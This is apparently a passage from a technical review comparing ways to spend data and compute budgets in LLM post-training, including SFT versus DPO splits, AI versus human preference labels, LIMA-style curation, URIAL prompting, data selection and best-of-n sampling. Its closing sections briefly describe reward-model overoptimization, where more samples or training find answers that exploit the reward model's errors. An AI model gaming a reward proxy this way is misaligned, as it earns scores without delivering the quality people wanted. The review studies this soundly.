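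Suppose the 25% split is the best one at 5,000 examples and scores 60 there, while the 75% split needs 20,000 examples to reach 60. Whether the 75% split is also near-optimal at 5,000 depends on its score there. A score of 54 would be within 10% of the best, even though the 25% split reaches 60 with a quarter of the data. A score of 40 would be far outside that range. In general, a split can be within 10% of the best and still need four times the data to match it if quadrupling the data raises its score by no more than about 11%, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11. For a 5% tolerance, the limit is a little over 5%.

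The available evidence suggests the curves are often that flat. Wang and colleagues report that the curves level off beyond 5,000 examples and the splits move closer together. On mathematics, Raghavendra and colleagues found a fourfold saving but only a modest advantage over SFT alone, which is what a flat curve would produce. The results are therefore compatible, though nobody has checked them on the same runs. The two teams used different learning rates, and Wang and colleagues scored summaries by word overlap with a reference, while Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. The region's width also doesn't determine its location. A region from 0% to 55% SFT is wide but excludes the 75% split.

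A tolerance on the total score can also hide large differences in what training achieved. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and about 2.3 at the larger budgets. A split that reaches 2.07 is within a 10% tolerance, even though it achieves less than a quarter of the possible gain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the broad regions may reflect this kind of saturation.

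A rough split is good enough for a team that has already bought its data and can accept a loss of 10%, but a team that wants to reach a given score cheaply has more reason to search for a better one. Likewise, when scores rise slowly with more data, a small improvement is enough to support a paper's claim that it matches a baseline with a quarter of the data. A better split between demonstrations and preferences could produce that improvement without any new method.

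Wang and colleagues also found that the plateau widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to preference labels. It nearly disappeared when they measured the budget in processor time, which makes DPO the more demanding stage. On mathematics, Llama models with 1 billion parameters had a single near-optimal split at every tolerance, and the 8-billion-parameter model's near-optimal region was only 25% wide at 10% tolerance.

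### Preference labels from people and from models

The comparisons so far have used the same source of labels on both sides. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a version that uses AI labels (RLAIF). They trained one reward model on human labels and another on a large language model's labels for the same preference data, then ran reinforcement learning with each. All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family, and people judged the results.

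| Measure | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the SFT model, summarization | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the SFT model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless, harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the RLAIF model over the RLHF model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is a tie. The SFT model's harmless rate was 64%. Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of AI and human labels. They estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one, so the same money would have bought over ten times as many AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues later compared the two at equal spending. Their results agree for small budgets, but they also found that a large human dataset could overtake the AI labels on helpfulness.

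The quality of the AI labels had a fairly small effect on the results. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human annotators in 78% of cases and the smallest in 63%. But people preferred the model trained on the smallest model's labels to the SFT model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% achieved with the largest model's labels. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used an even smaller labeller, with 125 million parameters. Models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters trained on its labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, and sometimes better.

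Lee and colleagues also combined human and AI labels, but this did no better than human labels alone. Pooling can fail when the AI's preferences differ from people's. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, the AI prefers it 60% of the time, and a team pools 1,000 human labels with 9,000 AI labels. The pooled estimate will be close to 61%, whereas the human labels alone would have given 70%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. More AI labels reduce the random error but not the AI's ten-point bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies this situation, with a small human-labelled set, a larger AI-labelled set and separate probabilities for human and AI preferences. In such a design, the human labels are useful mainly for measuring the AI's bias.

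### AI feedback against a stronger SFT baseline

Lee and colleagues trained their summarization baseline on summaries from a Reddit dataset, whereas the AI feedback came from a much larger model. Their main results include no baseline trained on summaries written by the larger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of baseline for general instruction following.

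Open-source projects at the time commonly ran SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues trained three versions of each base model on the same prompts. For the first, they ran SFT on GPT-3.5 answers to all the prompts. For the second, the RLAIF version, they used a tenth of the prompts for SFT on GPT-3.5 answers and the rest for DPO with GPT-4's labels. For the third, the new baseline, they used only SFT on GPT-4 answers.

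RLAIF raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5 answers for almost every base model. But SFT on GPT-4 answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When the team also used GPT-4's answers in the SFT stage of RLAIF, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. Most of the apparent gain from AI feedback therefore came from using a better model.

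The experiment favoured AI feedback, because the model that labelled the training pairs also judged the final answers, with the same instructions. It equalized the number of prompts rather than the cost. Sharma and colleagues argue that a label can cost more than a demonstration because the labelling model has to read two answers. In Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics task, however, a label cost about half as much as a demonstration, and at that ratio the GPT-4 baseline would have cost nearly twice as much as RLAIF. The difference probably matters little, because in Sharma and colleagues' own test with Llama 7B, SFT on a tenth of the prompts did almost as well as SFT on all of them. A much cheaper GPT-4 baseline should therefore have performed about the same.

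Their explanation is that feedback can only reinforce answers that are in the data. They illustrate it with a simulated choice among 100 actions, in which the teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Copying the teacher works better than learning from preferences over the student's own choices, because those include hardly any good actions to reinforce. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) later showed that preference training can improve a model even when the preferred answer in each pair is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers. Preference data can therefore be useful when no stronger teacher is available to write demonstrations.

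Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics results are a partial check on Sharma and colleagues' main finding, because GPT-4o both wrote the demonstrations and scored the answers for the preference pairs. Preference training still helped when the demonstrator and scorer were equally strong, but only modestly.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People may not write excellent answers when they have to produce thousands, but they can still recognize answers better than their own. GPT-4 has no such difficulty writing long, detailed answers. Human annotators may therefore be unable to provide, at any reasonable price, demonstrations as good as the ones that made AI feedback look unnecessary.

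### A few good labels or many poor ones

With a fixed budget, a team also has to choose between accurate labels and cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), using yes-or-no questions about text, so their evidence covers classification rather than open-ended answers. They trained Llama 3 8B on poor labels from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then on correct labels. They assigned notional prices of $1 to each correct label and $0.10 to each poor one.

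The paper reports the best mixture as a share of the number of labels. Converted into a share of the money, the results look like this:

| Budget | Accuracy | Poor labels, share of labels | Poor labels, share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

A team with very little money cannot afford enough correct labels to train on, but poor labels still move the model in roughly the right direction. Once the team has enough poor labels, more of them add little, and additional money is better spent on correct ones. With a large budget, poor labels are no longer worth buying.

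Putting two example questions with poor labels in front of each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65. This needed almost no labels and helped as much as some of the extra spending, but the gain disappeared at $257. A baseline without such a prompt can therefore make a method for combining labels look better than it is.

The dollar thresholds depend on the model. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the smallest number that OpenAI's service accepted. If this trend continues, newer and larger models will need few correct labels for tasks they already have the knowledge to do, and cheap labels will become much less appealing. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence about the effect of scale weak, and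 GPT-4o mini differed from the Llama models in more than size.

*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) extends the problem to preference judgments. It divides a budget between true labels and cheaper human preferences over AI-generated outputs in order to estimate a statistical quantity. In its setting, a method that uses only preferences does not converge on the right value, so some of the budget has to go to true labels. This result concerns estimation rather than language model training, but it is consistent with the failure of DPO without demonstrations.

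### Choosing which pairs to label

A team that has decided how many preference labels to buy can still choose which pairs to send to the annotators. Sampling more answers costs much less than human labelling. Eight answers to a prompt give 28 possible pairs, compared with one pair from two answers, so a team could generate eight and pay for a label only on the most informative pair.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out which pairs those are for DPO. Under their assumptions, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable value of the KL-penalized reward is at most

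$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ a constant. The matrix $I$ describes how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects its answers. $\Sigma_D$ describes how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction, and the dagger marks its inverse. The shortfall is large if a direction matters for the answers and the labelled pairs say little about it. Han and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same expression, so apart from the constant, no other way of training on the same pairs can do better.

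Suppose two directions matter equally and arbitrary pairs give 0.9 units of information on one and 0.1 on the other. The trace is 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 11.1. Pairs that give 0.5 units on each lower it to 4, so the same guarantee needs only 36% as many labels. The ideal choice of pairs depends on the best model, which is unknown, so Han and colleagues calculate it from the starting model.

They tested the method on two older language models. For film reviews, they trained GPT-2 Large on 175 labels and got a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than with arbitrary pairs. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, they trained Pythia 2.8B on half or 60% of 160,800 pairs. GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on the selected pairs more often than the one trained on arbitrary pairs, at all three sampling temperatures they tried.

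*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with newer models and a different selection rule. The study used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and an AI judge labels some of the pairs. The rule picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it had no consistent advantage in win rate over picking pairs at random with the same labelling budget. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long.

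The rule did help in one unstable setting, training Gemma 2B for harmlessness. With random pairs, the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges because some runs collapsed, but with selected pairs it hardly changed. Stronger models showed much smaller differences. Win rate alone is a poor measure here because, with the weakest judge, models could win more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on the benchmarks.

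The two studies do not contradict each other. Han and colleagues choose all the pairs before labelling begins, while Oh and colleagues choose them repeatedly from the current model's answers, which may already be informative enough for random choice to work. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule. If human labels cost hundreds of times as much as AI labels, a slow selection step that saved even a modest share of the human labels could be worthwhile. For current models, nobody has shown such a saving against randomly chosen pairs, so a paper that proposes a new way to select pairs needs random selection from the same pool as its baseline.

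## Small curated datasets when the curation is counted

Finding, writing or scoring the examples for a small, carefully chosen dataset can take more resources than the dataset saves in training. A budget measured only by the number of examples leaves out this work, so it understates the resources used.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for small datasets in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without preference labels or reinforcement learning.

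| Source | Examples | How the team chose or made them |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | High-scoring questions from many communities, each with its top answer, after automatic filters for length and style |
| wikiHow | 200 | How-to articles sampled across 19 categories |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | Stories and poems that the team picked by hand from popular posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | One random example from each of 50 language tasks, some with light edits |
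| The team itself | 200 | The team's own prompts and answers, all in the tone of a helpful assistant |

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as better or equally good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 answers written by an OpenAI model.

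Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough. In follow-up tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the model, while removing the quality filters lowered its score by half a point on a six-point scale.

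The percentages include ties, so people still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Only the Alpaca model shared LIMA's base model, so the other comparisons cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of pretraining. Even LIMA's and Alpaca's training answers differed in source and quality as well as number. Their comparison shows that 1,000 good answers can beat 52,000 weaker ones, but it does not establish the broader claim that alignment needs little data.

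### The hours behind the examples

The figure of 1,000 leaves out most of the work. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 answers, averaging 334 tokens, and describe the writing as laborious. They also read through Reddit posts. Preliminary experiments had shown that a consistent answer format helps, so the final set also depended on earlier attempts. The usual measure of error on held-out text did not predict answer quality, so they picked the final model by hand from several saved versions, using 50 further prompts. The budget also omits the unpaid work of the people who wrote, rated and moderated the posts on Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

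Zhou and colleagues don't price any of this, but a rough estimate is possible. If each answer takes 20 minutes to write and a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, the 200 answers cost about $3,300. Fine-tuning made 15 passes over 750,000 tokens, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 running at 300 trillion operations per second would need about four hours, which costs $11 at the transaction price given earlier. At GPT-4o's price of $0.0023 per demonstration, 52,000 machine-written examples would cost about $120, though that price is for short mathematics answers and no such model was on sale in early 2023. At this scale, curating a dataset by hand therefore saves a little money on compute but spends much more on researchers' time.

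### The longest answers as a baseline

If hand curation is worth the effort, the resulting dataset should beat one that a program can pick in seconds. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 46.3% of its comparisons with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on LIMA's hand-curated data and lost 28.3%. It also beat a model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest answers only 3.5 out of 5, so selecting by its ratings would have excluded them.

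The two models wrote answers of similar length, so model judges' preference for long answers is less likely to explain the result. LIMA's training answers were also more than twice as long as the long Alpaca ones. People told to ignore length preferred the longest-answers model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgments. The human study did not include LIMA.

On standard benchmarks, the advantage over LIMA's data is small and not consistent:

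| Base model | Benchmark | LIMA's 1,000 | Longest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 2.74% | 3.16% |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 6.76% | 7.13% |
| Llama 2 13B | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 5.64% | 4.80% |
| Llama 2 7B | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| Mistral 7B | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.18 | 5.32 |

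LIMA's data also did better in the direct comparison on Llama 2 13B. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, it raised Llama 2 7B's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the longest answers added only about one point. Overall, the two datasets performed almost equally well, so the hours spent curating LIMA brought little benefit. However, these models are much smaller than the one LIMA was built for. Zhou and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trains more stably with at least 2,000 examples, so careful curation may help more at 65 billion parameters.

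When GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 longest answers, the models trained on them won 59.9% of comparisons with LIMA's models and lost 20.2%, on average across the three base models. The rewriting takes only 1,000 calls to a cheap model. The improvement may come from GPT-3.5's writing rather than from the selection. Similarly, a better teacher explained most of the apparent gain from AI feedback in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

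Selecting answers by length requires a pool of 52,000 to choose from. A team that starts without data has to pay for all of them, then discards 98%. This method lowers training costs but not annotation costs, unless the pool is free.

### A prompt instead of training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method that requires no training. URIAL puts the same 1,011-token text before every question. The text describes how a good assistant behaves and gives three example questions with carefully styled answers. The base model then answers the new question in the same style.

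The idea came from comparing base models with their aligned versions. Lin and colleagues had the aligned version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 questions, and at each token they checked what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice matched the aligned model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2% of the time. The larger differences were mostly in words such as "However" and "Here", and in refusals. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the base model was always continuing the aligned model's answer up to that point. A few changed tokens can also change behaviour a lot, because a single early token can decide whether the model helps or refuses.

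Lin and colleagues had OpenAI models score the answers from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version, and Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF. The weaker Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, below the tuned version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues still expect training to be necessary for tasks such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

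The lead did not hold up on a standard benchmark with newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up:

| Base model | URIAL, first question | Official version, first question | URIAL, follow-up | Official version, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
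| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first question only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, two of the three base models in the original paper. It lost on every follow-up question, partly because its examples contain none. Adding a second exchange to each of the three examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

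Much of URIAL's success also came from its text-generation settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With these settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. A paper that compares a trained model with a base model at unsuitable settings will therefore credit training with some of the improvement that better settings could produce. This problem also affects reinforcement learning papers.

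Zhao and colleagues gave prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. On the first question of a conversation, the two methods did equally well with Mistral up to about 50 examples, after which fine-tuning did better. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better at 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Fine-tuning handled follow-ups better on both models. Prompting is therefore a serious alternative to training for a team with only a few dozen good examples and single questions to answer.

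The prompt has a running cost, because the model has to process its 1,011 tokens for every question. At 2 operations per parameter per token for reading and 6 for training, the prompt uses as much compute as LIMA's fine-tuning after $q$ questions, where

$$2P\times 1{,}011\times q = 6P\times 15\times 750{,}000 .$$

The model size $P$ cancels, and $q$ is about 33,000. A busy service reaches that number quickly. Lin and colleagues point out that a service can store the results of processing a fixed prompt and reuse them, which removes most of this computation.

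Prompts also take curation, and counting only the examples in the final prompt leaves that work out. To find a good fourth example for URIAL, Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates and ran MT-Bench for each. The best one raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-question MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. It also raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which was not used in the search, from 7.28% to 8.61%. For Mistral, the same procedure raised the MT-Bench score but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate.

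### Where the hypothesis stands

The superficial alignment hypothesis has survived in a weaker form. Critics, including Lambert, took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance on a task, and found that scores usually keep rising with more data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a measurable quantity. Given a model with weights $\theta$, they ask how short a program can be and still reach performance $\delta$ on a task $T$ with the model's help. That minimum length is the task's complexity:

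$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{\text{program}}\{\text{length}:\ \text{score}\ge\delta\}.$$

The program contains whatever adapts the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the team looked for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on that length.

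Before any adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, but much longer programs added little. Pretraining did not make every task simple. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made almost no difference, although the post-training data had included material for the same benchmarks.

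A short program may still take a lot of work to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the final program, not the procedure that produced it, and they tried many settings for each method. A half-kilobyte program is therefore no evidence of a small budget, just as a dataset of 1,000 examples was not.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the hypothesis by intervening in models' internal activity at different stages of training. The results support the hypothesis for how models represent text. But in some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer, so the hypothesis does not hold for the model as a whole.

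### Selection under a compute budget

Programs can also do the curating. Papers on automatic selection usually fix the number of examples and ask which method picks the best ones. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, instead fixed the total compute $K$ for selection and training together:

$$\max_{S\subseteq D}\ \text{score}(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{\text{train}}(S)+\sum_{x\in D}C_{\text{select}}(x)\le K.$$

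Here $D$ is the whole pool and $S$ is the selected part. The training compute depends only on the examples in $S$, but the method has to score every example in $D$, including those it rejects.

They compared four methods with random selection on a pool of 95.7 million tokens. BM25 scores an example by the words it shares with samples of the target task, and the embedding method uses a small model to compare their meanings. The perplexity method measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. LESS, which takes the most compute, calculates how training on each example would change the model and favours examples whose changes would help on the target task. The last two methods used a 7-billion-parameter model to score the pool.

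With Yin and Rush's operation counts, it is possible to work out how much data a random selection could use for the same compute. Training on the whole pool once takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations for Llama 2 7B and 4.8 × 10¹⁹ for the 70-billion-parameter version. If each method selects 5% of the pool, the shares are:

| Method | Operations for selection | Random share at equal compute, 7B model | Random share at equal compute, 70B model |
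|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Embedding | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6% | 5% |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 39% | 8% |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 189% | 22% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, selecting data with LESS takes more compute than it saves in training. Training on 5% of the pool instead of all of it saves 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, but choosing that 5% takes 8.3 × 10¹⁸. Even if the selected data were as good as the full pool, the team would have used less compute by training on everything. With the 70-billion-parameter model, LESS's selection only has to beat training on a random 22% of the pool.

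Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2.5% to 100% of the pool, and tested them on knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. When they counted only the training compute, LESS was consistently best. When they also counted the compute used for selection, BM25 and embeddings beat perplexity and LESS at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The more compute-intensive methods took the lead only at 70 billion parameters, once the selected data exceeded 5% of the pool. Yin and Rush conclude that such methods are almost never the best use of compute.

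Yin and Rush used the runs with the two smaller models to estimate when the compute-heavy methods become worthwhile. The model in training has to be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity and about 10 times as large for LESS. The ratio matters because a larger model uses more compute per training token, while the compute for scoring stays the same. The results at 70 billion parameters agree with the estimates, but Yin and Rush did not train a model near 35 billion, where perplexity should break even. They also made only one pass over the data. A second pass doubles the compute saved by training on a smaller dataset, which in the LESS example would be just enough to offset the compute used for selection.

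### When a selected set repays its cost

Selection only has to be done once, so reusing the selected data changes the result. If a team selects 5% of the pool with LESS and then trains Llama 2 7B on it 20 times to compare settings, selection and training together take 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 9.0 × 10¹⁹ for 20 runs on the full pool. If the selected 5% is as good as the whole pool, LESS reduces total compute as long as the team does at least two runs.

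Random selection is a harder rival. With $R$ runs, it can use

$$5\%+\frac{184\%}{R}$$

of the pool each time for the same compute, because 184% is LESS's selection cost as a share of one full pass. At 20 runs this is 14% of the pool, and at 100 runs it is 7%.

Yin and Rush also considered a team that scores the pool once and then selects a different dataset for each of several tasks. On the knowledge test with the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best methods that use less compute at 10 tasks and outperformed them at 20. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them at 5 tasks and outperformed them at 10.

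The hours spent curating LIMA's examples were also spent only once. Divided among all the models since trained on the published examples, they may come to very little per model. A team that writes its own thousand examples for a single model has to count all the hours toward that model.

### Random selection from millions of examples

Researchers often test selection methods by choosing 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, but developers often train on hundreds of thousands. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used two datasets with millions of examples to test methods that need no outside model. Almost none of them significantly beat random selection. Diversity mattered more than quality, and length was a better guide than the quality scores. The length result agrees with the success of training on the longest Alpaca answers.

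Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, trained Llama 2 7B on them and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks:

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 |
| Random | 44.5 |
| NV-Embed, a large embedding model | 45.3 |
| Random, balanced across data sources | 47.5 |
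| GTR, a small embedding model | 48.0 |
| Tülu 2, a mixture chosen by people | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

RDS+ represents each example with the hidden states of a language model, normally the one the team plans to train, and picks the examples closest to samples of the target tasks. It performed clearly best. Random selection balanced across sources scored three points higher than plain random selection, and the balancing required no extra compute. NV-Embed scored between the two, so a paper could report it as a success or a failure depending on which baseline it used.

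RDS+ has to run the model over the entire pool, so it uses compute more efficiently than random selection only when the selection is large. If all examples are equally long and training makes two passes, the compute for selecting 10,000 examples with RDS+ and training on them could instead train on about 980,000 random examples. For 326,000 selected examples, the random equivalent is about 1.3 million, only four times as many. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ becomes more efficient from roughly 326,000 examples, and at that size it also came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool.

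RDS+ had a smaller lead with newer data. When the team selected 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ averaged 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7, and the official Tülu 3 mixture 73.3. RDS+ also used samples resembling the benchmark questions to choose its examples. When the team used samples from an unrelated set of user questions instead, its average fell to 67.3, far below random selection, although the same change had lowered the average by only half a point on the older pool. A team that does not know what its users will ask therefore has good reason to keep random selection as an option.

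### Curating preference pairs

Curating preference data takes similar resources. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public DPO datasets under identical training settings. In most of the datasets, a reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. The team combined the better pairs from all five into UltraMix, which has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the originals. Across 14 benchmarks, a version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.0 when trained on UltraMix and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, and UltraMix had similar leads with seven other models.

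A 70-billion-parameter model judged every prompt considered for UltraMix, and a reward model scored both answers in every pair. By a rough count, doing this for TuluDPO's pairs alone takes 2.7 times as much compute as the smaller dataset saves in one training run of an 8-billion-parameter model. This assumes that prompts are as long as answers and that each prompt is read once. A team would recover the compute spent on curation after three such runs, though the curation would be worthwhile sooner if the team also values the higher score.

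The final recipe was the third attempt. The first, with 170,000 pairs, beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on the Llama model. Djuhera and colleagues checked which benchmarks had suffered, then added 17,000 pairs for mathematics and code, and later 3,000 for following instructions. Most of the two-point lead came from these revisions, so part of it may come from fitting the recipe to the benchmarks. The main results don't include a baseline of 190,000 pairs chosen at random from the same five datasets, which would show how much the judging contributed beyond mixing the sources. Djuhera and colleagues have published their annotations, so another team could run this comparison without repeating the judging.

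## Best-of-n sampling as a baseline for training

Best-of-n lets a team use a reward model without further training the language model. It needs the same preference labels as reinforcement learning but uses the compute when generating answers instead of during training. If a trained model can't match best-of-n with the same reward model, its training has made poor use of that reward model. A trained model that does match best-of-n saves the compute needed to generate the extra answers.

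### Distance from the starting model

Suppose someone ranks every answer a model might give to a prompt by its score, and $u$ is the share of answers that score lower than a particular one. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

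At n = 16 this comes to 1.84 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The calculation assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a model has two possible answers and gives each half the time, even endless sampling can only raise the better one's probability from 0.5 to 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. For long answers, which rarely repeat, the formula is close to exact.

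Because best-of-n's KL divergence from the original model is easy to compute, researchers can compare the method with a trained model at equal divergence, but this does not equalize the compute used per question. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises the formula's value from 1.84 to 4.55 nats, about 2.5 times, while the compute per question rises 16-fold. A trained model generates one answer per question regardless of its divergence from the original model.

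Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n does for the same gain in reward. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the divergence. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how strongly different methods have optimized a model.

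### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning, 2021 to 2023

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web. They also trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and tried best-of-n with 4, 16 and 64 answers. For the 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to the fine-tuned model's single answer 68% of the time. They preferred the answer of a model trained with PPO to that same single answer 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little improvement over best-of-64 alone.

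The best-of-64 system made 64 attempts at each question and the PPO model made one. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this extra compute and the chance to visit many more websites may explain part of the difference. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by the fine-tuned model and best-of-n, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO. Choosing the fine-tuned baseline's number of training passes and sampling temperature more carefully closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and reinforcement learning.

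*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite ranking with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and n = 1,024. Crowdworkers compared each system's answers with those of OpenAI's DaVinci003. The fine-tuned model won 44.3% of comparisons, best-of-1,024 won 50.7% and PPO won 55.1%. PPO's lead over best-of-n is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. Best-of-16 won 51%, so taking 64 times as many samples brought no improvement.

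More samples can stop helping because they make it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's errors. Dubois and colleagues saw this overoptimization with human labels and with simulated annotators that disagreed about as much as people do. When they used labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were much more consistent than people's, the effect disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. A study that relies on such consistent simulated labels could therefore favor the wrong method.

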